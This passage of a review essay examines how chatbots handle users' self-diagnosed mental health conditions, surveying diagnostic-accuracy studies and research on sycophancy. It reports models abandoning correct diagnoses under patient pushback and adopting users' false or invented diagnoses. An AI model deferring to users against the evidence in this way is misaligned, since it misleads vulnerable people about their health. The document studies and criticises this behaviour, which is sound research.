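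Some earlier research is more favourable. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* describes seven vignette studies in which models generally did well, sometimes as well as professionals or better. Scoring methods may explain part of the difference, because checking only whether the right diagnosis appears on the model's list doesn't penalise a long list.

### Errors that depend on the disorder and the person

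A model can score well overall and still do badly on particular disorders. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared how well models and mental health professionals diagnosed personality disorders from first-person accounts, which are closer than textbook cases to what users type. Google's Gemini Pro models averaged 65.5%, about 22 percentage points above the professionals. But the models as a group recognised only 3.5% of the cases of narcissistic personality disorder. They also greatly overdiagnosed borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods, relationships and self-image. Because borderline personality disorder can resemble bipolar disorder, a model that overdiagnoses it could talk a user out of a correct bipolar label.

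Models also have trouble judging how confident to be. *MentalBench* (2026) tested them on 24,750 artificial cases covering 23 disorders, some with important details missing. Leading models answered direct questions about the DSM criteria well, but their confidence was unreliable when disorders shared symptoms. This is a serious weakness for judging self-diagnoses, because the conditions people commonly diagnose in themselves each resemble many others.

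A model's accuracy may also depend on the patient's age. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* tested GPT-4 and two other older models on Chinese hospital records and found lower accuracy for adolescents and young adults. Many people in these age groups now take mental health questions to chatbots.

There is less evidence on ADHD and autism. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared 35 doctors and psychologists with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on neurodevelopmental cases. The researchers gave each model the same 20 cases three times to see whether its answers changed. They report that the models, like the human experts, were inconsistent. A developer can cheaply run the same test on an assistant.

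Models can also miss a disorder even when the symptoms are obvious. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) examines whether models discount symptoms because the person still functions, copes well or has support. If they do, a user with depression who mentions doing well at work may get false reassurance.

### Models that conduct the interview

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether models can gather the facts themselves. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra interview 101 adult volunteers in Persian, for up to 16 exchanges each. The model followed fairly simple instructions with 52 of them. With the other 49, it also kept private notes and consulted the ICD and guidance from psychologists. It then read each transcript and either suggested possible disorders or withheld a diagnosis.

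Two psychologists read the same transcripts without knowing which version had produced them. The fuller system's decisions about whether to suggest any disorder matched theirs in 79.6% of cases, compared with 65.4% for the simpler one. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. A match also doesn't show that the model named the right disorder. Since the psychologists had only the transcripts, they couldn't consider anything the model had failed to ask about.

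The researchers also tested the system on 81 simulated patients, each played by a language model from a written profile. The fuller system's first choice was exactly right for 60.5% of them, compared with 51.9% for the simpler version. Psychologists who interviewed 30 other simulated patients of the same kind diagnosed 29 correctly. The comparison is rough because the cases were different, but it suggests that a better interviewer could have learned more.

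In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemini model to interview patients better. The model interviewed simulated patients, and the training reinforced responses that earned high scores. Psychiatrists then played the patients in 60 scenarios, once with the trained model and once with the original, and other psychiatrists rated the transcripts. The raters judged the list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3% of the trained model's interviews and 33.3% of the original's.

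Both models were told to take a structured history, but the trained one typically took 60 turns and the original took 8. Much of the improvement may come from asking more questions, and few people who casually ask a chatbot about ADHD will answer 60 of them. Even the trained model left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of 127 simulated interviews. It also underestimated urgency in 12.9% of 256 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 30.5% for the original.

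Models seem to be better at interpreting an interview than at conducting one. *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (Central Institute of Mental Health, 2026) describes a study in which ten models and 108 mostly junior clinicians assessed 100 psychiatric features in each of three simulated interviews. The two best models averaged 72% accuracy from the transcripts, compared with 68% for the clinicians, who also had the video. When information was incomplete, clinicians more often inferred an answer, while the language model more often marked the feature as impossible to assess. Neither group had to make a diagnosis, and three interviews are too few to support a general ranking.

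### What happens when ordinary people ask

The best evidence on ordinary users concerns physical illness. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, none of them psychiatric, including gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

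Participants imagined having the symptoms, named the conditions they thought relevant and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group did about as well as these participants on the level of care but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the participants using the models named one, about 47% of the comparison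 group did.

Some of the accuracy disappeared because the models didn't have all the facts. They mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from about 95% with the full scenario. But more of it disappeared afterwards, when participants left that condition out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were right, so participants were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

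Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. One user described severe stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Two others told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care. It told the other to rest in a dark room, without asking how the headache had started.

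Some participants also asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss. "Could this be ADHD?" is the same kind of question.

OpenAI told The New York Times that it had retired the model in the study and that current models are much better at health questions (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, reprinted in The Star). The company's own data suggest that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Such questions should help when users leave out facts, but they don't directly help users recognise which suggestion is right. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so we don't know how much of the gap remains.

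The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models playing the users. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they had trouble with different scenarios than people did. The simulated patients in the two interview studies are more elaborate, but they may still be easier to interview than real people.

Someone describing their own life may do better than a participant working from a script, because they can answer questions the script doesn't cover. But someone who already believes they have ADHD may mention only what fits that diagnosis. The trial can't show which effect is stronger.

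### Systems that ask questions and order tests

Microsoft's MAI-DxO shows how well AI can diagnose when it can ask questions and order tests before settling on an answer. It simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

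These results, published in Science in October 2026, are strong evidence that a system can choose its own questions and outperform doctors on simulated medical cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they don't show how patients would fare. Microsoft has planned a hospital study.

They also provide little evidence about psychiatric self-report. MAI-DxO can order a blood test or a scan, but a chatbot that needs more evidence of ADHD or depression usually has to ask the same user again, whose view of their past may have changed since they adopted the label. The published cases also had a known diagnosis, while some chatbot users have no disorder.

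### How a designer can use the model's judgement

A model's judgement is good enough to suggest other explanations for a user's symptoms. Even the older models found about three quarters of the correct diagnoses in written cases, and a wrong suggestion does less harm when it is offered as a possibility to check than when it is stated as a conclusion. The assistant should keep the list short and explain how to tell the possibilities apart, because Bean and colleagues found that people choose poorly from a model's suggestions.

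Models can also help identify what is still unknown, but they shouldn't decide alone when they have asked enough questions. The omissions in Schmidgall and colleagues' study are a good reason to specify the essential ones in advance, including questions about safety and past mania.

The numbers don't justify telling a user that they have a disorder. In the earlier comparison of the two errors, an assistant had to be at least 75% sure before confirming a label. Only o3-pro reached a positive predictive value that high in the study by Sarma and colleagues, and it was given complete cases in which almost every patient had a disorder. It also missed 28 of the 163 correct diagnoses, so the numbers don't justify ruling out a disorder either. An assistant also shouldn't give a figure such as "80% likely" unless the developer has checked it against the outcomes of real assessments.

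Current models are stronger than o3-pro and will probably make fewer of these mistakes on written cases. But even a model that interprets every case perfectly can't account for a manic episode the user never mentioned. Before letting an assistant confirm users' self-diagnoses, a developer would need to test it with real users and compare its answers with independent clinical assessments.

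## Keeping the answer from bending to the user's label

Most of the accuracy studies above didn't suggest a diagnosis to the model. Users who have diagnosed themselves do, often in their first sentence, and models tend to move towards the user's view even when the symptoms don't support it. An assistant has to resist this tendency without ignoring the user's view, which may well be right.

### Where the tendency to agree comes from

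Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare two replies and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that developers also have little commercial incentive to change this, because people prefer to return to a chatbot that agrees with them. Developers do sometimes act, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it reversed an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

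Ordinary conversation also depends on accepting what the other person takes for granted. If a friend asks where to buy a lead for her dog, you assume she has one. Someone who asks "How do I manage my ADHD at work?" takes the ADHD for granted in the same way, and a model that just answers has accepted the label without considering it. Linguists call this acceptance accommodation. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky used the concept in a 2026 paper to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

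Models often go along with false assumptions in medical questions. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested them on cancer patients' questions that contained false assumptions, and no leading model of the time corrected more than 30% of those assumptions. *MedRedFlag* (2026) compared models' replies with clinicians' on more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit that needed redirecting. The models often answered the question as asked even when they had detected the faulty premise, so better medical knowledge alone would not fix the problem.

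Training a model to sound warm can make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on factual and medical questions.

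The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points when the user stated a wrong belief and expressed an emotion. People who diagnose themselves often do both, as in "I'm so tired of failing at everything, and I'm sure it's ADHD." The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions.

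Three of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and they did about as well as the originals or better. This suggests that the warmth is the cause, not the extra training. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

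Instead of retraining a model, many developers put "be warm and supportive" in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. When Ibrahim's team tried this, the effect was smaller and less consistent than with retraining, but in the worst case, when users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by 14 points.

### What agreement does to people

The best evidence on how sycophancy affects users is about quarrels rather than diagnoses. In the *Science* version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

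The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, for eight turns, with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that might disagree with them. On a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues report that people rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher. A developer who relies on user ratings will therefore tend to choose the more sycophantic assistant.

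In a related experiment, the team found that how convinced people were depended on whether a reply took their side. Whether it sounded friendly or machine-like made no detectable difference. A friendly tone therefore doesn't seem harmful in itself, but Ibrahim's results show that training a model to sound friendly can also change what it says.

A reply can contradict the user and still be sycophantic if it tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them. Similarly, a user who is self-diagnosing might write "I'm probably just lazy" and get the answer "You're not lazy, this is how ADHD works."

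We don't know whether an assistant's agreement strengthens a user's belief about a diagnosis as much as it strengthens a belief about a quarrel. People who have argued with a friend have a reason to want to be right, but a user who dreads bipolar disorder may hope the assistant disagrees.

### A test with fixed symptoms and false beliefs

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this problem in diagnosis. It used 1,391 medical cases, 527 from exam questions and 864 from harder published case reports, all rewritten in the first person. Nine models each read a case and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then argued for a particular diagnosis over three turns.

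The simulated patient never added a symptom or a test result, so the model had no new clinical reason to change its diagnosis. The patient argued for one of five things: the correct diagnosis, a close but wrong one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome". The patient also argued in one of four styles. One version was anxious and had been reading online, another couldn't face the model's diagnosis, a third said that other chatbots disagreed, and the fourth claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had repeatedly dismissed.

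On average, the models adopted the patient's false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free models of the two most widely used chat assistants, adopted a close but wrong belief in only 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations and Google's older Gemma-3-27B did so in half.

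The models adopted the patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations when the patient claimed a rare disease, compared with averages of 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three patient styles. This is worrying because many people who diagnose themselves have a similar story, with years of waiting, doctors who didn't listen and a great deal of reading. The story may be entirely true, and it is a good reason to take the person seriously. But it is weak evidence of which disorder they have, because people with other conditions get dismissed too.

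The researchers also included two patients who named no disease. One asked only practical questions, and the other kept saying that something about the diagnosis didn't feel right. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis changed after three turns, and the models' accuracy on the exam cases before and after a patient argued for a close but wrong diagnosis.

| Model | Changed after practical questions | Changed after bare disagreement | Changed after a close but wrong belief | Exam accuracy, before and after the wrong belief |
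|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 48% | 30% | 60% → 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 63% | 42% | 43% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6% | 43% | 34% | 55% → 44% |
| MedGemma-27B | 5% | 41% | 48% | 46% → 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 79% | 65% | 48% → 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6% | 92% | 79% | 40% → 8% |

Simple disagreement swayed most models more than a specific wrong belief did. A model can consider and reject a diagnosis the patient proposes, but it can only satisfy a patient who simply objects by offering a different one. Even when patients did name a belief, the models switched to a third diagnosis that neither side had started with in 19.5% of conversations. Similarly, if a user keeps rejecting "this could be depression", a model might suggest anxiety, then ADHD, then bipolar disorder, even though the user has said nothing new about their symptoms.

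Changing a diagnosis does harm only if the first diagnosis was better. When Claude Sonnet 5 started with the correct diagnosis on an exam case and the patient argued for a similar but wrong one, the model still gave the correct diagnosis after three turns 79% of the time, compared with 18% for Gemma-3-27B.

These percentages may not apply directly to self-diagnosis, because the cases come from general medicine and use clinical terms that few users would type. The researchers also simulated the patients, used three-turn conversations in English, and turned off the models' reasoning modes. The averages also include several small or older models that few people use for health advice.

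Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for psychiatric labels. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) comes fairly close. It uses simulated users with depression who ask the chatbot to confirm harsh beliefs about themselves or who keep playing down their symptoms. This tests whether a chatbot goes along with depressed thinking, but not whether it gives in to a user's self-diagnosis.

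Models may handle psychiatric labels better or worse than other labels. Psychiatric disorders overlap, so a mistaken self-diagnosis will usually be close to the a correct one, and close but wrong diagnoses were the hardest for most models to reject. But *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026) reports that users' pushback changed models' answers more easily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases.

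### When a user's belief should change the estimate

A model can give some weight to a user's belief without being sycophantic. People know things about themselves that they haven't told the model, so a user's belief that they have ADHD is some evidence that they do. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more common the belief is among people with ADHD than among similar people without it.

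Suppose the symptoms and history alone suggest a 20% chance of ADHD, and people with ADHD are three times as likely as the others to claim it. It is easiest to work with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × 3 = (0.20 / 0.80) × 3 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. If the factor of three is right, it is reasonable for an assistant to raise its estimate from 20% to 43% when the user gives the label.

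If the user then repeats the claim, the probability should stay at 43%, because people who mistakenly believe they have ADHD will also repeat themselves. A model that treated each repetition as new evidence would go from 43% to 69% after the first repetition and 87% after the second, which is past the 75% that the earlier example required for confirming a label.

The factor of three is only an illustration and could easily be lower. If 60% of people with ADHD say they have it and 20% of people without it say the same, the factor is three. If popular videos persuade more people without ADHD, so that 30% of them say they have it, the factor falls to two and the 20% estimate rises only to 33%. The factor also shrinks if the user based the belief on the same lost keys and missed deadlines that the assistant has already counted. The assistant shouldn't apply the factor at all to a figure like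 the Yorkshire clinic's, which already reflects people's suspicion that they have ADHD.

New facts should carry more weight than repetition. "My school reports say the same thing from the age of seven" should raise the estimate, even if the user says it angrily. "Another chatbot agrees with me" should hardly change it, because the other chatbot was probably given the same account and may have been sycophantic. A user's report that their therapist suspects ADHD counts for more, since the therapist has met them and may have asked about things the chatbot hasn't.

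### How a self-diagnosis can feed itself

A student who has watched some videos about ADHD might ask a chatbot, "Is it an ADHD thing that I can't start essays?" She mentions that she also loses her keys, but not that she sleeps five hours a night. The chatbot agrees that trouble starting tasks is common in ADHD. She then remembers interrupting a friend last week and forgetting a birthday, and mentions both. The chatbot says these fit the pattern too, and by the end of the evening she is sure she has ADHD.

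In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) call this kind of exchange a "one-person echo chamber", in which the model repeats the user's own interpretation in what looks like an outside opinion. Their experiment tested whether GPT-4o associates ADHD symptoms with men or women, and did not measure this effect.

Researchers have studied most of the steps separately, but usually in other settings:

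| Step | What researchers have found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks a leading question | Models often accept false assumptions in questions about cancer and other health problems | Tests with psychiatric labels |
| The user gives a selective account | In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important information | Whether users leave out the facts that don't fit their label |
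| The chatbot agrees | Models adopted false beliefs in 23.2% of simulated medical conversations | Tests with psychiatric labels and real users |
| The user recalls more symptoms | People who received false feedback about their symptoms or test result tended to report more symptoms afterwards | Tests with a chatbot |
| The user becomes surer of the label | Sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right in a quarrel | Tests with diagnoses |

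No study has followed a self-diagnosis through all five steps, so we don't know how often the whole loop happens or how far it goes. The loop could also stop early if the student mentions her sleep without being asked, loses interest, or notices that the chatbot agrees with everything.

An assistant can most easily break the loop at the second step, by asking for facts that someone who believes the label is unlikely to volunteer. If it asks the student about sleep before it comments on the essays, it can weigh her answer against the symptoms she remembers later.

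### Advice that follows the label

A label can change an assistant's answers even when the conversation isn't about the diagnosis. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested this by asking six models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. Each dilemma had two options and related to one of 12 stereotypes about autistic people. The models gave 345,000 answers in total, some to messages that included a statement such as "I am autistic" and some to the same messages without it.

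Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, mostly towards caution. The models more often told autistic users to turn down invitations, avoid confrontation, stick with what they knew and stay home instead of going on a date. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining a social invitation 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5% of the time otherwise. Across the six models, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as common.

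The models had to choose one of two options, so the study probably exaggerates the difference a user would notice in a normal reply that discusses both. All six models are also old now. The researchers checked whether the models were treating autistic users like people who had said outright that they were introverted or obsessive, but that explained only part of the change.

Wohn's team then showed some of the results to 11 formally diagnosed autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice affirming because it gave them permission to skip an exhausting evening. Others found it infantilising, and one said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics." It would be hard to write one rule that suits all of them.

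The risk is greater for someone who has the wrong label. A user who believes they are autistic but has social anxiety will mention autism in the same words as an autistic user would, and may get advice to stay home. Avoiding people usually keeps social anxiety going, so this advice would be the opposite of what treatment involves. An assistant can reduce this risk by basing its advice on what the user says about the situation. If someone says that bars are painfully loud, it can suggest a quieter place to meet, which helps whether or not they are autistic.

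### What reduces sycophancy

Training a model on medical material seems to help. Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B share a base model, but Google trained MedGemma further on medicine. When the user's belief was close but wrong, Gemma changed its leading diagnosis in 79% of conversations and MedGemma in 48%. MedGemma still adopted an invented disease in about one conversation in four. No one has tested whether extra training on psychiatry would help in the same way with psychiatric labels.

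The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sycophantic. In Manoranjan's study, the larger Llama model changed its diagnosis less often than the smaller one (65% versus 80%), but the small Qwen3.5-9B changed its diagnosis less often than either. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites a test in which larger models were much less sycophantic, while Manoranjan and colleagues cite earlier work in which sycophancy grew with size. A developer can't assume a larger model will solve the problem.

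The user's exact words also matter. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 fairly small models and found that some ways of stating a belief influenced them more than others. "I think I have ADHD" and "I'm certain I have ADHD" may therefore get different answers, even when the user describes the same symptoms.

A direct instruction may be the simplest way to reduce sycophancy. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to draw out sycophancy, and had another model score the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). With no special instruction, the average score was 2.21. It fell to 1.16 when the system prompt told the model to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises. With a longer procedure, in which the model first had to check the facts and write down whether it should agree, the average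 was 1.42.

These results are promising but need repeating. The judge was itself a Gemini model, and Keough checked its scores against those of a five-person panel of himself, three family members and one other person. The prompts were also all attempts to get the model to go along with something it shouldn't. A model that objected to everything would have scored very well, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction also makes a model dispute true beliefs.

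Keough's longer procedure resembles a common proposal to have the model form its own estimate before it considers the user's label. Manoranjan's results suggest that this isn't enough. All nine models gave their diagnosis before the patient stated a belief, and many abandoned it anyway. High confidence didn't prevent this. The models rated their confidence in nearly every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 42% of those it had rated 5 when the patient merely disagreed.

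The model probably has to keep its first estimate of how likely the condition is until there is a reason to change it. Users who diagnose themselves often give the label first, so a developer could remove it from the message, have the model estimate the probability from the remaining facts, and record the result. When the model later considers the label, a rise from 20% to 43% might be reasonable, but a rise to 80% would suggest that it is deferring to the user.

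The assistant can also say what evidence would change its view. For example, evidence of similar trouble in primary school would make ADHD more likely. The user can then look for that evidence instead of repeating the claim, and the assistant has a standard to apply if the user pushes back. This seems sensible, but none of these studies tested it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem in training. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* suggests training models to stand by a disagreement with the user instead of softening it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. *TD-DPO* (2026) describes a way to train models to be less sycophantic in conversations about support for autistic people.

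Warning users about sycophancy does much less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less and thought it slightly less objective, but they came away about as convinced that they were right as people who saw no banner.

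The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The strongest warning could plausibly have reduced conviction by anywhere from zero to 0.2 standard deviations. The banner also didn't change how understood people felt, which may be part of why the agreement still influenced them. A line under the chat box saying "AI can make mistakes" is vaguer than these warnings, and a developer shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

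### Handling pushback

When a user disagrees, the assistant first has to work out whether the message contains a new fact, as angry messages often do. A user who writes "No, you're wrong, I was like this long before the divorce" is pushing back, but is also reporting that the symptoms came first. The assistant should take that into account and tell the user it has done so. If it can't tell whether the message contains anything new, it can ask why the user thinks the answer is wrong.

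Suppose a user has said that school went well and that the trouble began at nineteen, and the assistant has replied that this makes ADHD less likely. The user answers, "You're just like my doctor. I know it's ADHD." This adds no new information about the symptoms, so the assistant's estimate shouldn't change. The assistant could say something like, "It must be tiring to hear this again, and I could be wrong. I still doubt it's ADHD because the problems seem to have started late. If a parent or an old school report describes the same problems in primary school, I'd think ADHD was much more likely."

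That reply acknowledges the user's frustration and the uncertainty that was there from the start. It also briefly repeats the reason, so that the user can challenge it if it is wrong. For example, she might add that school went well only because her mother organised everything, which would be useful new information.

The assistant should not offer a different disorder just because the user dislikes the first suggestion. It should also not gradually move from "less likely" to "possible" to "it does sound like ADHD" because each step seems small and polite. *TD-DPO* cites research showing that sycophancy accumulates over a long conversation. The assistant would catch this drift by comparing its current answer with its first and naming the fact that justifies any difference.

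If the user repeats the claim, the assistant doesn't need to keep arguing. It can say that it and the user see this differently, then move on to whatever the user needs help with.

### Disputing a label that is correct

A model that has learned not to agree can make the opposite and equally serious mistake of arguing with users who are right. If only 20% of the users who say they have ADHD actually do, an assistant that disputes every claim will be right 80% of the time but wrong about everyone who has the disorder.

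Manoranjan's team also ran their test with patients who argued for the correct diagnosis. On the exam cases, Claude Sonnet 5 started with a wrong diagnosis in about 40% of conversations and switched to the right one in 6.7% of all conversations, so it accepted a correct suggestion roughly one time in six. Llama-3.1-8B accepted about three in four correct suggestions, but it accepted wrong ones nearly as often. Every model except the small Mistral-7B accepted correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, though the difference was small for two of them.

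It isn't clear that Claude Sonnet 5 should have accepted more of the correct suggestions, because the patients gave no new evidence. But the result shows how a developer could reduce sycophancy by making a model less willing to change its answer, and so cause it to disregard some of what users know about themselves.

The models also dropped correct diagnoses that the patient agreed with. When a model's first diagnosis was correct and the patient argued for it, each of the nine models still ranked it first after three turns at most 77% of the time. The researchers think this happened because some of the simulated patients had instructions to object no matter what the model said. If so, the models were reacting to the tone of the message and missing that the patient agreed with them. If a user writes "Why does nobody believe I'm depressed?" and the assistant already thinks depression is likely,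 it should tell them so.

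## Choosing whether to validate, redirect or question

People who think an assistant shouldn't diagnose anyone still disagree about how it should respond to a self-diagnosis. Many autistic advocates want it to accept the label, professional bodies want it to send the user to a clinician, and clinicians who meet self-diagnosed patients often recommend asking questions. They disagree partly because "validate" has two meanings.

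### Two meanings of "validate"

"Validating" a self-diagnosis can mean acknowledging the experience ("That sounds really hard") or confirming the label ("Yes, that's depression"). One person can therefore support validation and another oppose it without actually disagreeing, because they are using the word in different senses.

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) criticises chatbots for validating users' views when they should challenge them. Underhill and Foulkes argue that people who use diagnostic language are often in distress that others need to understand, even when they don't have the disorder. An assistant can follow both pieces of advice in one reply by acknowledging what the user is experiencing without confirming the diagnosis.

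The distinction doesn't resolve every case, because some people care about the label itself. *Increasing self- and desired psychiatric diagnoses among emerging adults* (Neumann, Steiner-Hofbauer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 93 Austrian clinical psychologists about patients who arrive with a self-diagnosis or hope for a particular diagnosis. One psychologist said that many of these patients are searching for an identity and are very hurt when they don't get the one they want. Such a patient may take sympathy without the label as a refusal.

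### The argument for accepting the label

Many autistic and neurodiversity advocates regard self-identification as a legitimate form of self-knowledge. Their strongest argument draws on epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a source of knowledge. In one form, listeners believe a person less because of prejudice, as when a doctor dismisses a woman's account of being autistic because she makes eye contact. In the other, people lack the concepts to make sense of their own lives. For example, a woman who grew up when nobody around her had heard of autism in women may have spent forty years thinking she was rude.

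On this view, a self-diagnosis can repair some of the damage. The person now has a concept that explains her life, and she has evidence that no clinician can observe in an hour. An assistant that won't take her seriously without a formal diagnosis repeats the original wrong, most often to people who can't afford an assessment. Karasavva and colleagues also note that self-diagnosis may empower people, because it lets those with lived experience help define a condition that a few experts used to define alone.

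Critics reply that knowing an experience well doesn't reveal its cause, so a man who finds supermarkets exhausting can't tell from that alone whether the reason is autism, social anxiety or migraine. Advocates can answer that he rarely needs to know, since accepting a wrong label does no harm if he just wants a quieter way to shop. This is convincing for shopping, but not when he wants medication or when another cause needs treatment.

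The argument from injustice requires listeners to give a person's account the weight it deserves. An assistant therefore shouldn't doubt a user because she is young, female or articulate, but it can still treat her self-diagnosis as uncertain.

### The argument for referral

Professional bodies take the most cautious position. Olivia Uwamahoro, who co-chairs the American Counseling Association's working group on AI, says people should not use AI in a crisis or to diagnose a mental health condition. The American Psychological Association tells the public that generative AI "cannot diagnose or treat psychological disorders". It points out that clinicians also use tone of voice, facial expression and a person's history, most of which a chatbot never receives.

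Language models often name the right disorder in written cases, so the claim that they "cannot diagnose" is more convincing as a claim about responsibility than about ability. A licensed clinician has supervised training, follows a code of ethics, answers to a licensing board and in many places must report a serious risk of harm. The clinician can also see the patient again in a month and correct a mistake, whereas nobody follows up with a user who closes the chat believing they have bipolar disorder.

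The main objection to referral is that it may not help the user. In the DISCOVER trial, advice to see a professional did not noticeably increase treatment, and someone at the start of a two-year wait has already followed that advice. A developer may also use referral to protect itself, leaving the user with the problem.

Supporters of referral can reply that an assistant can do more than refer. The American Psychological Association accepts in its 2026 guide that AI can help people organise their thoughts, explore coping strategies and prepare for appointments, according to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*. The association also advises users to prompt AI to challenge their thinking. In its survey, 40% of psychologists were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help when no professional is available. Its 2025 advisory includes support for people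 on long waiting lists among the questions that still need research. The profession's position therefore rules out diagnosis by chatbots but allows a good deal of conversation.

### The argument for asking questions

Clinicians who write about self-diagnosed patients tend to treat the label as a starting point. Underhill and Foulkes suggest that a clinician and a young person could both use a self-diagnosis to help understand the young person's difficulties. Some of the Reddit commenters they studied also proposed working together, with patients knowing most about themselves and clinicians knowing most about diagnosis. In 2024 Underhill and Foulkes wrote that guidelines for clinicians could follow after more research, and that adolescents should help write them.

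In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 56% of psychologists said they always or often ask about a patient's motives when they suspect the patient wants a particular diagnosis. The psychologists also ask for concrete detail. One said that patients often report a short attention span but, when asked, say they can concentrate on a lecture for one or two hours. If the psychologists reach a different diagnosis, they explain step by step what the expected one means, why it doesn't fit, and how the alternative can be treated. One reported that patients usually understand and accept such an explanation.

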